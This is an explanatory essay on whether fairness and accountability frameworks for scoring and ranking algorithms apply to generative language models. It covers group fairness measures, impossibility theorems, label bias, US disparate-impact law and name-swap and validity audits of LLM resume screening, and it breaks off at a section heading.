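# Whether responsible-AI frameworks built for classification and ranking algorithms carry over to generative language models

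## Two kinds of system and what responsible-AI frameworks ask of them

Responsible AI is the work of keeping AI systems fair, safe and accountable to the people they affect. A responsible-AI framework is a set of principles, tests, records and duties with that aim. *Who is Responsible?* (Raza, Qureshi and colleagues, 2025), a survey of the field, traces the principles back to an earlier generation of predictive systems. Hospitals, schools, personnel departments and welfare agencies used such systems to score, classify or rank people. These are decision-support systems, meaning that someone uses their output when making a decision about a person.

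Generative language models ("language models" for short) came into the same workplaces later. They produce text piece by piece in response to a written prompt. A hospital may now use a scoring system to estimate each patient's risk of sepsis and a language model to draft the discharge letter. People disagree about how far the methods developed for scoring systems also work for language models, and the disagreement is hard to follow without knowing how each system produces its output.

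### Software that scores, classifies or ranks

A decision-support system starts from a fixed set of facts about a person. Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan, in *Classification*, a chapter of their textbook on fairness and machine learning, write these facts as X and the unknown matter of interest as Y. Y is usually 1 or 0: the applicant repays the loan or does not. From X the system computes a risk score. The ideal score is

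r(x) = P(Y = 1 | X = x),

which is the share of people with the recorded facts x for whom the outcome occurs. A threshold t then turns the score into a class: everyone with r(x) above t counts as a "yes". A ranking system sorts people by score and takes as many from the top as there are places.

The score need not come from machine learning. The body mass index, weight in kilograms divided by the square of height in metres, is a risk score if a clinic uses it to predict who will develop diabetes. If the threshold is 30, a person 1.76 metres tall who weighs 68 kilograms scores about 22 and counts as low risk. At 93 kilograms, the same person would score just over 30 and count as high risk. According to the chapter, the index overstates risk for taller people, so its errors affect some groups more than others.

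Such a system can be tested because Y often becomes known later. Evaluators can then compare the system's predictions with the recorded answer or outcome, which is called the ground truth. The true positive rate is the share of people with the outcome whom the system flagged, and the false positive rate is the share of people without it whom the system flagged. Lowering the threshold raises both. Most fairness measures compare rates like these between demographic groups.

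Wang, Kapoor and colleagues (2023), in *Against Predictive Optimization*, found 47 applications that make predictions about individuals to inform decisions about them, and studied eight closely. Four of the eight come from the sectors relevant here.

| Sector | System | What it estimates | Recorded outcome | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Healthcare | ImpactPro (Optum) | Medical risk | Healthcare costs | Whether a patient enters a programme for high-risk patients |
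| Education | Navigate (EAB) | Dropping out | Varies by school, e.g. graduation within four years | Whether to offer a student extra help |
| Employment | HireVue | Job performance | Success in the job after joining | Whether to hire or to invite to the next round |
| Welfare | Allegheny Family Screening Tool (Allegheny County) | Child maltreatment | Foster placement or multiple referrals within two years | Whether to investigate a family |

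The recorded outcome is often only a stand-in for what the organisation cares about. ImpactPro predicted healthcare costs, which are low for people with poor access to care, however ill they are. The decision can also change the outcome. If a college helps a student whom the software flagged and the student stays, the records don't show whether the student would have stayed without help. Because of these and other flaws, Wang and colleagues think any such system should be considered illegitimate until its developer shows how it avoids them. So the older systems are not necessarily a good standard of conduct, even though how to test them is well understood.

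### The parts of a framework

Patro, Agrawal and colleagues (2026), in *Responsible AI for General-Purpose Systems*, list eight widely accepted principles, among them fairness, explainability, robustness and governance, along with the practices that put them into effect, such as impact assessments, documentation templates and red teaming (deliberately trying to make a system produce harmful output, to find its weaknesses). Frameworks differ in vocabulary and emphasis. Most of their working content comes down to the following parts:

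- A defined purpose. The organisation states which decision the system informs, about whom, and which uses are off limits.
- Data checks. Someone asks whether the data behind the system resemble the people it will meet. The Public Safety Assessment, a US tool for pretrial detention decisions, rests on 1.5 million cases from 300 jurisdictions. According to Wang and colleagues, violent reoffending in some places that use it is less than a tenth as common as in those cases, and its thresholds there led to over-detention.
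- Fairness measures, which compare selection rates or error rates across groups.
- Accuracy testing against ground truth, preferably where the system will work. The health-records company Epic reported that its sepsis tool scored between 0.76 and 0.83 on a common measure: the chance that a randomly chosen patient with the condition gets a higher score than one without it. Guessing scores 0.5. A 2021 study of the tool found 0.63.
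- Explanation of which facts produced a given output, in terms that staff or the affected person can follow.
- Human review, in which a person with the power to overrule stands between the output and the decision.
- Records of the data, the tests, the versions and the decisions.
- Monitoring, which repeats the tests after launch because populations and working practices change.
- A responsible party. Usually there are two candidates: the developer, which builds the model or product, and the deployer, which puts it to use on people. Someone has to answer for errors and hear complaints. When a Dutch fraud-detection algorithm wrongly accused 30,000 parents, many of them on incorrect data, they had no recourse.

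Several of these parts depend on features of the kind of system described above. Selection rates can be compared only if the system makes selections, and accuracy can be tested only if there is a correct answer. Monitoring is simplest when the same input gives the same output a month later. A system that generates text does not automatically meet any of these conditions.

### How a language model produces text

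A language model works with tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a stretch of text, it computes a probability for every token that might come next. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, a standard textbook, use the prompt "So long and thanks for" and, for simplicity, a vocabulary of four words. The network gives each word a raw number: 1.2 for "all", 0.9 for "the", 0.1 for "your" and −0.5 for "that". A formula called softmax converts these numbers u into probabilities that add up to one:

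P(word i) = exp(uᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(uⱼ/τ)

With τ, the "temperature", set to 1, the result is .44 for "all", .33 for "the", .15 for "your" and .08 for "that".

The software must then pick one. Greedy decoding always takes the most likely word, here "all". Sampling picks at random according to the probabilities, so it chooses "the" about one time in three. Either way, the software adds the chosen token to the text, and the model computes new probabilities from the longer text. An answer that starts with "the" will therefore probably continue differently from one that starts with "all". Temperature controls how strongly sampling favors the more likely words. At τ = 0.5 the probability of "all" rises to .59, at 0.1 it rises to .95, and at 10 the four words are almost equally likely.

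Greedy decoding would in principle give the same answer to the same prompt every time, but developers seldom use it for general text because the results are generic and repetitive. Deployers also cannot always choose it. In *Fast, Cheap, and Fair?*, Ul Haq, Rigoni and colleagues (2026) used two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Luna and GPT-6.1 Sol, to score CVs against job descriptions. With reasoning switched on, both models could be run only at the default temperature.

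Their experiment gives an idea of how much this variation matters. They ran 572 CVs from 11 occupations through each model seven times, changing nothing between runs. For each pool of candidates, they averaged each candidate's seven scores to get a reference shortlist of five, then counted how many of those five were missing from each run's shortlist. On average, 18% were missing with GPT-6.1 Sol and 30% with GPT-6 Luna, partly because the models tended to give many candidates the same score, which created ties at the cut-off. With two "decision models", which return probabilities directly and write no text, 3% and 0% were missing.

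*Making every stage of medical device document assessment with large language models deterministic* (2026) reports another repeat test, covering fourteen commercial deployments of language models that assessed documents about medical devices. None returned the same output every time for every prompt, and twelve changed at least one label. One item concerned whether a study had included at least two glucose meters, with ten measurements per glucose level on each. In three of five runs on the same day, Claude Opus 5.5 answered that it could not determine this. In the other two, it cited different studies within the same document and reached opposite conclusions. The test measured only repeatability, so it does not show which answer was right.

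A second difference from decision-support systems is the model's purpose. Developers first train a language model to predict the next word in very large amounts of text, then on examples of instructions with suitable responses, and then on people's preferences between alternative responses. This training need not concern any particular decision about patients or claimants. It produces a general-purpose model that other organisations adapt to many tasks, often with only a system prompt, which is text that the software places before the user's input without showing it to the user. The system prompt for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 is 1,700 words long. Because the probability of each next word depends on the preceding text, two deployers with different system prompts can get quite different behaviour from the same model.

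### Scoring, drafting and conversation

In a scoring use, the deployer has a language model return a score, a class, a yes/no answer or a ranking. Jurafsky and Martin show the simplest way to do this, which is to give the model the words "The sentiment of the sentence 'I like Jackie Chan' is:" and compare the probabilities of "positive" and "negative" as the next token. The CV experiment was more elaborate. The models chose a level on each of seven criteria, such as required skills and seniority, and a fixed formula combined the levels into a score from 0 to 100.

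In a drafting use, the model writes text that a person reads and acts on. A social worker might use it to condense a year of visit notes into one page for the manager who decides whether support continues. In a conversational use, the model responds directly to a member of the public, a patient or a pupil, on topics that aren't fixed beforehand. A claimant might ask a benefits agency's chatbot whether a part-time job will affect next month's payment.

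The distinction matters because the outputs differ in how directly they lead to an allocative decision, which gives or refuses someone a good such as a job interview, a treatment, a school place or a benefit. In *Towards Effective Discrimination Testing for Generative AI*, Zollo, Rajaneesh and colleagues (2024) observe that a classifier's output often determines such a decision directly, which is why existing discrimination law can apply to it. They say the same of a language model that screens CVs and picks the interviewees. The one-page summary of the visit notes doesn't make such a decision, although it may well influence the manager who does. The chatbot's reply is even less directly connected to one, and it depends on what the claimant asked two or three turns earlier, which testers find hard to recreate.

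A chatbot's reply may thus contain nothing that a test for CV scores can measure. Whether the older frameworks carry over should be assessed separately for each use, and a single product may need more than one assessment. For example, a recruitment tool may write a summary of each candidate and attach a score to it.

### Three answers on offer

Published answers fall roughly into three groups, though not every author stays within one.

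Some hold that the frameworks carry over as long as testers examine the deployed system rather than the model inside it. Narayanan and Kapoor made an early version of this argument about misuse in *AI safety is not a model property* (2024), comparing building a model that nobody can misuse to building a computer that nobody can use for bad things. The AI Verify Foundation, a non-profit subsidiary of Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), applies similar reasoning to reliability in *Testing Real World GenAI Systems*, which calls for a shift from the safety of models to the reliability of the complete applications that contain them. It reports on a pilot, launched in February 2025, that paired organisations using such applications with outside testing firms. IMDA's *Starter Kit for Testing LLM-Based Applications for Safety and Reliability* (2026), a set of voluntary guidelines,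 keeps two familiar tests for bias in decisions. One compares results statistically across groups, and the other changes a selected attribute in the input to see whether the result changes. The kit offers no universal pass mark because a medical diagnosis application needs a different level of accuracy from a customer enquiry service.

Others would keep procedures such as pre-launch audits, record-keeping and monitoring, but redefine what organisations measure. *Toward Valid Measurement Of (Un)fairness For Generative AI* (2025) notes that early fairness research dealt with finite decisions, such as approving or denying a loan, whereas the unfairness of a generated text depends on its context and reader. It proposes a process for working out what "unfair" means in a given setting before choosing a metric. *Position: Fairness Failure in Generative Models is an Evaluation Problem* (2026) puts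 most of the blame on current evaluation practice, in which different test protocols can give opposite fairness verdicts on the same model. Raza and colleagues take a similar view. They retain the established principles but consider current evaluations inadequate, largely because these remain static and limited to single tasks.

The third answer is that general-purpose models need a new approach. Patro and colleagues write of a "need to rethink our approach" because generated text can vary in many more ways than a class or a score. For medicine, *Regulatory Science Innovation for Generative AI and Large Language Models in Health and Medicine* (2025) argues that regulators developed their current methods for models built to produce specific healthcare decisions or recommendations, that these methods suit language models poorly, and that regulatory authorities cannot oversee the remaining risks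 alone.

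## How fairness is measured for scores and rankings

Most fairness tests for scores and rankings check for group fairness, meaning equal rates across groups. There are several such rates, and the same tool can do well on one and badly on another.

For example, an employer might use a tool to pick applicants for interview. Group A has 600 applicants, of whom 300 are qualified. Group B has 400, of whom 100 are qualified. In both groups the tool selects 80% of the qualified applicants and 10% of the unqualified ones.

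| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 600 | 400 |
| Qualified applicants selected | 240 of 300 | 80 of 100 |
| Unqualified applicants selected | 30 of 300 | 30 of 300 |
| All applicants selected | 270 | 110 |
| Selection rate | 45% | 27.5% |
| Share of those selected who are qualified (precision) | 89% | 73% |

### Four measures for a classifier

Let G stand for a person's group, S for the tool's score, D = 1 for "selected" and Y = 1 for "qualified". Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, defines four common measures, some of them under other names:

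- Demographic parity requires equal selection rates: P(D = 1 | G = A) = P(D = 1 | G = B).
- Equalised odds requires equal true positive rates and equal false positive rates: P(D = 1 | Y = y, G = A) = P(D = 1 | Y = y, G = B), for both y = 1 and y = 0.
- Equal precision requires that a selected person be equally likely to be qualified in either group: P(Y = 1 | D = 1, G = A) = P(Y = 1 | D = 1, G = B).
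- Calibration applies to the score before anyone sets a threshold. People with the same score should be equally likely to be qualified whatever their group: P(Y = 1 | S = s, G = A) = P(Y = 1 | S = s, G = B), for every score s.

The employer's tool satisfies equalised odds exactly but fails both demographic parity and equal precision. Whether that is acceptable depends on whose position one takes. A qualified applicant has an 80% chance of an interview in either group. But group B gets far fewer interviews per applicant, and its selected candidates are less often qualified, which gives an interviewer who notices this a reason to treat them with more suspicion.

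Calibration is similar to equal precision, but a calibrated score can still have different precision across groups once a threshold is applied. Suppose everyone with a score above 0.5 gets an interview. If most of the selected people in one group score about 0.9 and most in the other score about 0.6, precision will differ even though each score means the same thing in both groups.

### The four-fifths rule

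The impact ratio is one group's selection rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group. For group B it is 27.5 / 45, or 0.61. New York City's hiring-audit law relies on this ratio, but the best-known threshold for it comes from the much older Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures, which four US federal agencies adopted in 1978. Under the guidelines, as they appear in the regulations of the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, or EEOC (2024), a ratio below four-fifths generally counts as evidence of "adverse impact", and a higher one generally does not.

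Under the Guidelines, a smaller gap can still count as adverse impact if it is both statistically and practically significant, or if the employer has discouraged one group from applying. A larger gap may not count if the numbers are small. For example, if an employer selects 9 of 20 applicants from one group and 3 of 10 from another, the ratio is 0.67, but one more selection from the second group would raise it to 0.89. In the main example, a gap as large as the one between 45% and 27.5% would occur by chance less than once in a million times.

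An employer may keep a tool that fails the test if a validity study supports it, for example by showing that the tool's results correlate with important elements of job performance. The study should also look for other procedures that are about equally valid and have less adverse impact. Evidence that justifies using a tool for pass/fail screening may not justify using it to rank people. The employer in the example might well be able to show that its tool is valid, since the tool is eight times as likely to select a qualified applicant as an unqualified one.

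### Why the measures conflict

The conflict in the example arises because the groups have different base rates, with 50% of group A qualified and 25% of group B. A more accurate tool would not remove the conflict. A perfect tool would select every qualified applicant and nobody else, so its selection rates would be 50% and 25%, and its impact ratio would be 0.5, which is worse than before.

Equal precision conflicts with equalised odds for a related reason. Write p for a group's base rate, PPV for precision, and TPR and FPR for the true and false positive rates. Chouldechova shows that

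FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × TPR.

The formula comes from counting the people the tool selects. In a group of N people, it selects FPR × (1 − p) × N unqualified people and TPR × p × N qualified ones. The ratio of the first number to the second is (1 − PPV)/PPV, and solving for FPR gives the formula. So if two groups have the same precision and true positive rate but different base rates, their false positive rates must differ.

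Suppose the employer wants 89% precision in group B too, while still selecting 80 of its 100 qualified applicants. The tool can select only 10 of the group's 300 unqualified applicants, a false positive rate of 3.3%, compared with 10% in group A. The selection rate in group B falls to 22.5%, and the impact ratio drops to 0.5.

A real dispute of this kind concerned COMPAS, a tool that estimates whether US defendants will reoffend. Journalists at ProPublica found that, among defendants who did not reoffend, the tool had rated Black defendants high risk nearly twice as often as white ones. The developer, Northpointe, answered that the tool was equally precise for both groups. Chouldechova examined 6,150 defendants from Broward County and found support for both claims. Precision was roughly equal at cut-offs of 4 or higher on the ten-point scale, while error rates differed across all cut-offs.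 In these data 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended, so a tool with equal precision could not have had equal error rates.

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for scores without a threshold. They considered three conditions:

- Each group's scores are calibrated in a stronger sense: of the people with a score of 0.7, 70% have the outcome.
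- People who have the outcome get the same average score in both groups.
- People who do not have the outcome get the same average score in both groups.

All three can hold together only if prediction is perfect or the base rates are equal. To see why, call the average score x for people with the outcome and y for people without it. Calibration makes a group's overall average score equal to its base rate p, so

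p·x + (1 − p)·y = p, which is the same as (1 − p)·y = p·(1 − x).

Unless x is 1, this means y/(1 − x) must equal p/(1 − p). Because x and y are the same for both groups, p/(1 − p) must be too, so the groups can't have different base rates. The only exception is x = 1 and y = 0, which is perfect prediction.

Kleinberg and colleagues show that scores can meet all three conditions, even approximately, only if prediction is close to perfect or base rates are close to equal. The theorem holds regardless of how the scores are produced, so it covers human judges, statistical models and, by the same reasoning, a language model that returns scores.

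Someone therefore has to choose which measure matters most for a given decision. Chouldechova considers demographic parity well suited to employment and admissions but hard to justify for predictions of reoffending. The consequences of a high score also matter. Some reoffending scores are used to direct support to people, and in those cases the more serious error may be missing someone who needed it.

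### Exposure in a ranking

When a tool ranks people, two groups can appear on the list in equal numbers and still get unequal attention, because readers concentrate on the top. Singh and Joachims (2018), in *Fairness of Exposure in Rankings*, proposed treating attention as something that a ranking allocates. Their approach gives each position j a value v(j), the share of users who examine whoever stands there. Researchers can measure this share with eye-tracking, or estimate it by swapping items and watching how users respond. A common assumption is a logarithmic discount:

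v(j) = 1 / log₂(j + 1).

The first six positions then get 1, 0.63, 0.50, 0.43, 0.39 and 0.36. A group's exposure is the average value of its members' positions, and demographic parity for rankings requires that

Exposure(A) / Exposure(B) = 1.

In a list of six candidates that alternates between the groups, group A holds positions 1, 3 and 5, for an average exposure of 0.63, and group B holds positions 2, 4 and 6, for an average of 0.47. Group B therefore gets 25% less exposure, even if each of its members scored only slightly below the person ranked just above. The survey *Fairness in Rankings and Recommendations* (2021) makes the same point about tiny differences in relevance, using an example with a gap of the same size. If the software tossed a coin to decide which group went first, expected exposure would be equal, but each list would still favour one group.

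Equal exposure does not depend on how well candidates fit the job. *Policy Learning for Fairness in Ranking* (2019) instead aims for exposure in proportion to a group's merit. Which is fairer depends largely on whether one trusts the measure of merit. According to another survey, *Fairness in Ranking* (2021), the case for equal exposure assumes that people's measured effort differs from their true effort.

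### When the recorded outcome is wrong

Similar doubts apply to the outcome label Y. *Introduction and Algorithmic Fairness (Part 2)*, a course reader by Stoyanovich and Wood, reprints an example from Kusner and Loftus. A lender might appear fair because it approves the same share of reliable borrowers with and without a disability. But if employers discriminate against people with disabilities, some of those people will fail to repay loans they could otherwise have afforded, and a test that starts from repayment records cannot detect this.

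The most influential case comes from healthcare. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, examined a commercial risk score of the same kind as ImpactPro. They had unusual access to the algorithm's inputs, its scores and the patients' later outcomes. Their main sample was 43,539 white and 6,079 Black patients at a large academic hospital from 2013 to 2015. Patients above the 97th percentile of risk qualified automatically for the extra-care programme, and the hospital asked doctors to consider it for others above the 55th.

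Like ImpactPro, the algorithm predicted costs, and it was calibrated for cost. Chicago Booth's *How Some Experiments Use Emails to Control for Systemic Bias* explains that Black and white patients with the same score went on to have similar costs. When the researchers compared illness instead, Black patients at the 97th percentile of scores had 4.8 chronic conditions on average and white patients had 3.8. The gap arose because poorer access to care had kept Black patients' costs down.

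A comparison of selection rates would not have exposed the problem either. Black patients accounted for about 12% of the patient-years in the data but 17.7% of the automatic selections, so their selection rate was roughly 1.6 times that of white patients. A four-fifths test would not have flagged a disparity against them. But they were also sicker, with an average of 1.9 active chronic conditions, compared with 1.2 for white patients. Obermeyer and colleagues simulated a fairer selection by replacing healthier white patients just above the threshold with sicker Black patients just below it, until the patients being swapped were equally ill. This raised the Black share of automatic selections to 46.5%.

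This type of error has become known as label bias (*Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink*). The manufacturer confirmed the finding on data from more than 3.5 million patients. It then worked with the researchers on a new label that combined predicted costs with the predicted number of chronic conditions, which removed most of the bias by one measure. The fix required someone to ask whether cost was the right thing to predict, and routine validation would probably not have prompted that question. *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* argues that cost would have counted as a reliable measure in a conventional validity evaluation, and the model would have passed.

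### Disparate treatment and disparate impact

US discrimination law distinguishes disparate treatment from disparate impact, and statistical measures relate mainly to disparate impact. Disparate treatment is intentional or direct discrimination, such as rejecting an applicant because of race. Zollo and colleagues explain that people often interpret the ban on disparate treatment to mean that an algorithm must not use group membership as an input. Disparate impact arises when a rule that looks neutral produces unjustified differences between groups. Even if the tool in the worked example did not use group membership, and so would avoid a disparate treatment claim, its impact ratio of 0.61 could support a disparate impact claim.

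A name-swap test is better suited to finding disparate treatment. The tester gives the system two files that differ only in a name or other sign of group membership. Kusner and Loftus point out that such experiments can underestimate discrimination, because few aspects of something as complex as ethnicity are as easy to change as a name.

The Office of Legal Counsel's *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII* (2026), an opinion from the US Justice Department, traces how disparate-impact doctrine developed in employment law. In *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), the Supreme Court ruled against an employer that required a high-school diploma or a passing score on a general intelligence test. Neither requirement was significantly related to job performance, and both disproportionately excluded Black applicants. Under the present statute, the complaining party must first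 show that a particular practice causes a disparate impact. The employer must then show that the practice is job-related and consistent with business necessity. If it does, the complaining party can still win by showing that the employer refuses to adopt an equally effective alternative with less impact.

The two doctrines can conflict. An employer could raise its impact ratio to four-fifths by setting a lower cut-off for group B, but it would then be treating people differently because of their group. The city of New Haven discarded the results of a firefighter promotion exam after white candidates outperformed others. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the Supreme Court held that this was disparate treatment, because the city lacked strong evidence that using the results would have made it liable for disparate impact.

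Federal agencies have recently changed their position. The EEOC's *Title VII and AI* (2023) discussed how existing adverse-impact rules might apply to AI selection tools, and several agencies affirmed in the Department of Justice's *Joint Statement on Enforcement of Civil Rights* (2024) that existing law covers automated systems. The 2026 opinion calls the Uniform Guidelines unconstitutional, on the ground that they pressure employers into race-based decisions. It would limit liability to practices that reflect a significant likelihood of intentional discrimination and would presume that selection procedures are job-related. An impact ratio of 0.61 would carry much less weight under that reading.

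The federal personnel office, OPM, has since removed the Guidelines from its own hiring rules, and the EEOC plans to rescind its part of them. The National Law Review reported in July that the EEOC's agenda projected final action in November 2026 and an effective date in January 2027. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reports that the proposal has gone to the White House for review. According to ABC News' *Education Department rescinds disparate impact rule* (2026), the Education Department will similarly no longer treat a school policy that disproportionately harms one group as discriminatory unless the discrimination is intentional.

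The statute remains in force. The Daily Report's *Beyond the Uniform Guidelines* (2026) advises employers that liability for disparate impact will outlast the Guidelines, and the experts Maurer consulted for *Disparate Impact Shift Puts HR in a Compliance 'Gray Area'* (2026) recommend that employers keep analysing adverse impact. The impact ratio is also still a useful measure, whatever its legal weight.

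### What the measures presuppose

Someone who wants to calculate any of these measures and rely on the result needs most or all of the following:

- A known population. A selection rate has a denominator, so the evaluator must know who applied or who was eligible. The mix of people matters too. The Guidelines warn that a special recruiting drive can make one group's applicants untypical and distort the ratio, and Chouldechova's formula shows that the same error rates give different precision where the base rate is different.
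- A recorded decision. There must be a yes, a no, a score or a position in a list for each person, which the evaluator can count.
- An outcome label. Error rates, precision and calibration all require one. The impact ratio and equal exposure do not, but an employer needs outcomes to justify a disparity. Labels are often incomplete as well as biased. An employer can see how the people it hired perform and never learns how the rejected would have done, so it can estimate precision more easily than true or false positive rates.
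- Known group membership. Obermeyer and colleagues could compare groups because the hospital's records included the race that patients had reported. The Guidelines require employers to keep records of a selection procedure's impact by sex, race and ethnic group. In July 2026 the EEOC (2026) proposed to abolish the EEO-1 series of employer reports, whose categories those records follow.
- A stable function from input to output. Randomness as such is not an obstacle. Kleinberg and colleagues allow a rule to split people with identical records between different scores, provided that the proportions are fixed. The Guidelines likewise expect employers to administer and score selection procedures under standardised conditions. If the supplier changes the tool or the deployer changes its instructions, the old figures may no longer describe it, and some researchers doubt that such figures can describe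 a general-purpose model at all.

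## Language models that score or rank job applicants

An employer can have a language model answer yes or no about each applicant, or give each one a score. The older fairness tests were designed for outputs like these. A tester can count the decisions, and can change one detail of a CV and run it again. The tests should therefore carry over to this use of language models if they carry over to any. Researchers have tried several of them on language models, and New York City law requires one.

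### Name-swap tests on fourteen models

Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, copied the design of field experiments in which researchers send fictitious applications to real employers, but replaced the employers with fourteen language models. They wrote four pairs of candidate profiles for each of 6,006 real US adverts for entry-level jobs, or 24,024 pairs in total. The two candidates in each pair had the same education, work history, age and gender. Only their names differed, with one name typical of Black Americans and the other typical of White Americans. Each model received one profile at a time and had to answer in one word whether the candidate should get a phone interview.

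| Model (release) | Share of "yes" answers | Gap in favour of White-coded names | Pairs with "yes" for the White-coded name only | Pairs with "yes" for the Black-coded name only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo (May 2023) | 91% | +2.12 points | 953 | 443 |
| GPT-4o-mini (July 2024) | 48% | −0.61 | 381 | 527 |
| Llama-3.1-8B (July 2024) | 42% | −3.01 | 1,460 | 2,183 |
| GPT-oss-120b (August 2025) | 13% | −0.16 | 1,382 | 1,421 |
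| GPT-5.4-mini (March 2026) | 78% | −0.14 | 871 | 904 |

The last two columns count the discordant pairs, in which the two candidates got different answers. Pairs with the same answer for both candidates carry no information about which group the model favours. Call the two counts b and c. For GPT-3.5-turbo the gap is (953 − 443) / 24,024, or 2.12 percentage points. If the names made no systematic difference, each of the 1,396 discordant pairs would be equally likely to go either way, and about 698 would favour each group. McNemar's test measures how far the counts are from that even split:

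χ² = (|b − c| − 1)² / (b + c) = (510 − 1)² / 1,396 ≈ 186.

Chance alone produces a value above 3.84 only one time in twenty, and above 10.8 one time in a thousand, so chance is not a plausible explanation here. Subtracting 1 corrects for using a smooth curve to approximate whole-number counts. For GPT-5.4-mini, the same formula gives 32² / 1,775, or about 0.6, well within the range of chance. The test assumes the pairs are independent, which isn't quite true of four pairs that share an advert. Gao and colleagues therefore also resampled whole adverts and got a range of 1.82 to 2.43 points for GPT-3.5-turbo.

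None of the thirteen later models significantly favoured White-coded names. Seven significantly favoured Black-coded names even after correction for testing fourteen models at once, two more did so only without the correction, and four showed no significant gap. The pattern for gender was similar. GPT-3.5-turbo favoured men by 1.92 points, while ten of the twelve other models tested favoured women, by as much as 5.80 points for Claude 3 Haiku. Gao and colleagues suggest that developers' later training against bias first overcorrected and then moved towards neutrality. They did not test this explanation, and only one model in the study dates from 2023, so the evidence for a trend is weaker than the evidence about individual models. The researchers regard a preference in either direction as a failure of equal treatment.

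A model can also have a gap near zero when it gives the two candidates in some pairs different answers, because these differences roughly cancel out between the groups. GPT-5.4-mini gave different answers in 7.4% of pairs, compared with 5.8% for GPT-3.5-turbo. GPT-oss-120b rarely answered yes, but in about six out of ten pairs with at least one yes, the other candidate got a no. The differences could come from the particular names or from the model giving different answers to the same prompt. Gao and colleagues set the temperature to zero and treated the answers as repeatable, but commercial systems often vary even at that setting. Running some pairs with identical names would have shown how much of the disagreement came from this variation.

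### Unequal treatment and unequal impact

The gap for GPT-3.5-turbo is statistically clear but small. The model answered yes for about 92% of the White-coded profiles and 90% of the Black-coded ones. Its impact ratio is therefore 0.98, far above the four-fifths threshold, and even Llama-3.1-8B has a ratio of 0.93. An employer who checked only the impact ratio could miss that a model treats people differently because of their names.

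A model can also pass a name-swap test and still favor one group of real applicants. The tester makes the two groups in the test equally qualified, but real applicants went to different schools, have different gaps in their employment and use different words for the same work. A model may respond to any of these differences, and some of them are correlated with race or sex. An impact ratio measures the combined effect, but only if the tester has data on real applicants and knows which group each one belongs to.

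*Evaluating the Promise and Pitfalls of LLMs in Hiring Decisions* (Anzenberg, Samajpati and colleagues, 2025) compares nine language models with Match Score, a scoring model from the hiring-software company Eightfold.ai, where all four authors work. It uses roughly 10,000 pairings of a real candidate with a real job from 2023 and 2024. The researchers removed names and other personal details from every CV before scoring, but the selection rates still differed by race. A name-swap test would have missed this difference because the models never saw the names.

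| Model | Accuracy (0.5 = guessing) | Lowest impact ratio by race | Lowest impact ratio by race and gender combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Match Score | 0.85 | 0.957 | 0.906 |
| GPT-4o | 0.76 | 0.774 | 0.773 |
| Claude 3.5 v2 | 0.77 | 0.684 | 0.624 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.75 | 0.809 | 0.620 |

Accuracy here is the chance that a successful candidate scores higher than an unsuccessful one. The paper concludes that employers should not rely on off-the-shelf language models for hiring without extensive safeguards, and that a purpose-built model can be more accurate and fairer.

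The authors' interest in the result is one of several reasons to treat the comparison with caution. Candidates counted as "successful" if they reached an on-site interview, an offer or a hire. This measures employers' choices, which may differ from who would have done the job well. If recruiters could see Match Score when they chose, it would also have had an advantage, because its scores could have influenced their choices. Match Score was trained on earlier hiring data, while the language models received only instructions. The authors also split the scores at each model's median, so that GPT-4o "selected" 68% of candidates. An employer with 200 applicants for one post selects a far smaller share, and the impact ratio at that cut-off could be quite different.

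Some of the lowest ratios also come from comparisons involving small groups. GPT-4o's ratio of 0.774 compares Native American applicants with Asian applicants, and its margin of error runs from about 0.70 to 0.85. The same model's ratio between Black and White applicants was 0.96. The most secure finding seems to be that removing names from CVs does not by itself equalise selection rates. It is harder to judge whether the remaining gaps reflect bias in the models, because groups may apply for different jobs with different qualifications.

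### Choosing the better-qualified applicant

Most audits of language models have looked only at bias, although an employer whose tool has adverse impact may also have to show that the tool is valid. *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening* (Castleman, Shen and colleagues, 2026) examines whether the models pick the right person.

Their difficulty was that nobody knows the correct ranking of real applicants. They got around it by constructing applicants whose ranking is hard to dispute. Write f(c) for everything true of candidate c, and X⁺ for the attributes that matter for the job. Candidate c should beat candidate c′ if

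f(c) ∩ X⁺ ⊃ f(c′) ∩ X⁺,

meaning that c has every relevant qualification that c′ has, and at least one more. If the two sets are the same, the candidates are equally good and a valid screener should decline to choose. The rule gives no answer when one applicant has a certificate and the other has longer experience, and many real choices are of that kind. Passing the test is therefore a minimum requirement.

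Castleman and colleagues collected 186 job adverts and had two language models, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, write a CV for each that met exactly the stated requirements. They produced weaker versions by removing one, two or three required qualifications, and stronger ones by adding preferred qualifications. Nine models compared the CVs in pairs and could abstain.

When the candidates differed by three qualifications, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4 picked the better one 98% or 99% of the time. When they differed by one, GPT-5 was right in 83% of the pairs written by Claude and 90% of those written by Gemini. Claude Sonnet 4 was right in 87% and 93%, and GPT-4o-mini in only 50% and 59%. Most errors were abstentions. The typical model chose the weaker candidate in only 7% of its errors, although the small Llama 3.1 8B did so in 65%. An abstention does little harm if a person then looks at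 both CVs, but more if the software treats it as a rejection.

The models did worse when the candidates were equally qualified and abstaining was the right answer. These CVs also indicated race and gender, either through a name or through something explicit, such as an award from a professional association for one group. Most models abstained less than 90% of the time. Sometimes a model acknowledged that the candidates were equal but then chose one for a false reason, such as better formatting when the CVs were formatted much the same way. When the researchers made the models choose, White men had the lowest selection rates overall, a difference in the same direction as Gao and colleagues found in later models. GPT-5 showed almost no difference between groups.

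The newest models in the test date from 2025. Larger and newer models did better, so current ones would probably score higher. But the constructed CVs were easier than real ones. When Castleman and colleagues repeated the test with anonymised CVs posted on an online forum, the share of correct choices fell by nine percentage points on average. The test also measures only whether a model matches CVs to adverts correctly, so even a perfect score would not show that the chosen applicants do the job better.

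### How the question is put

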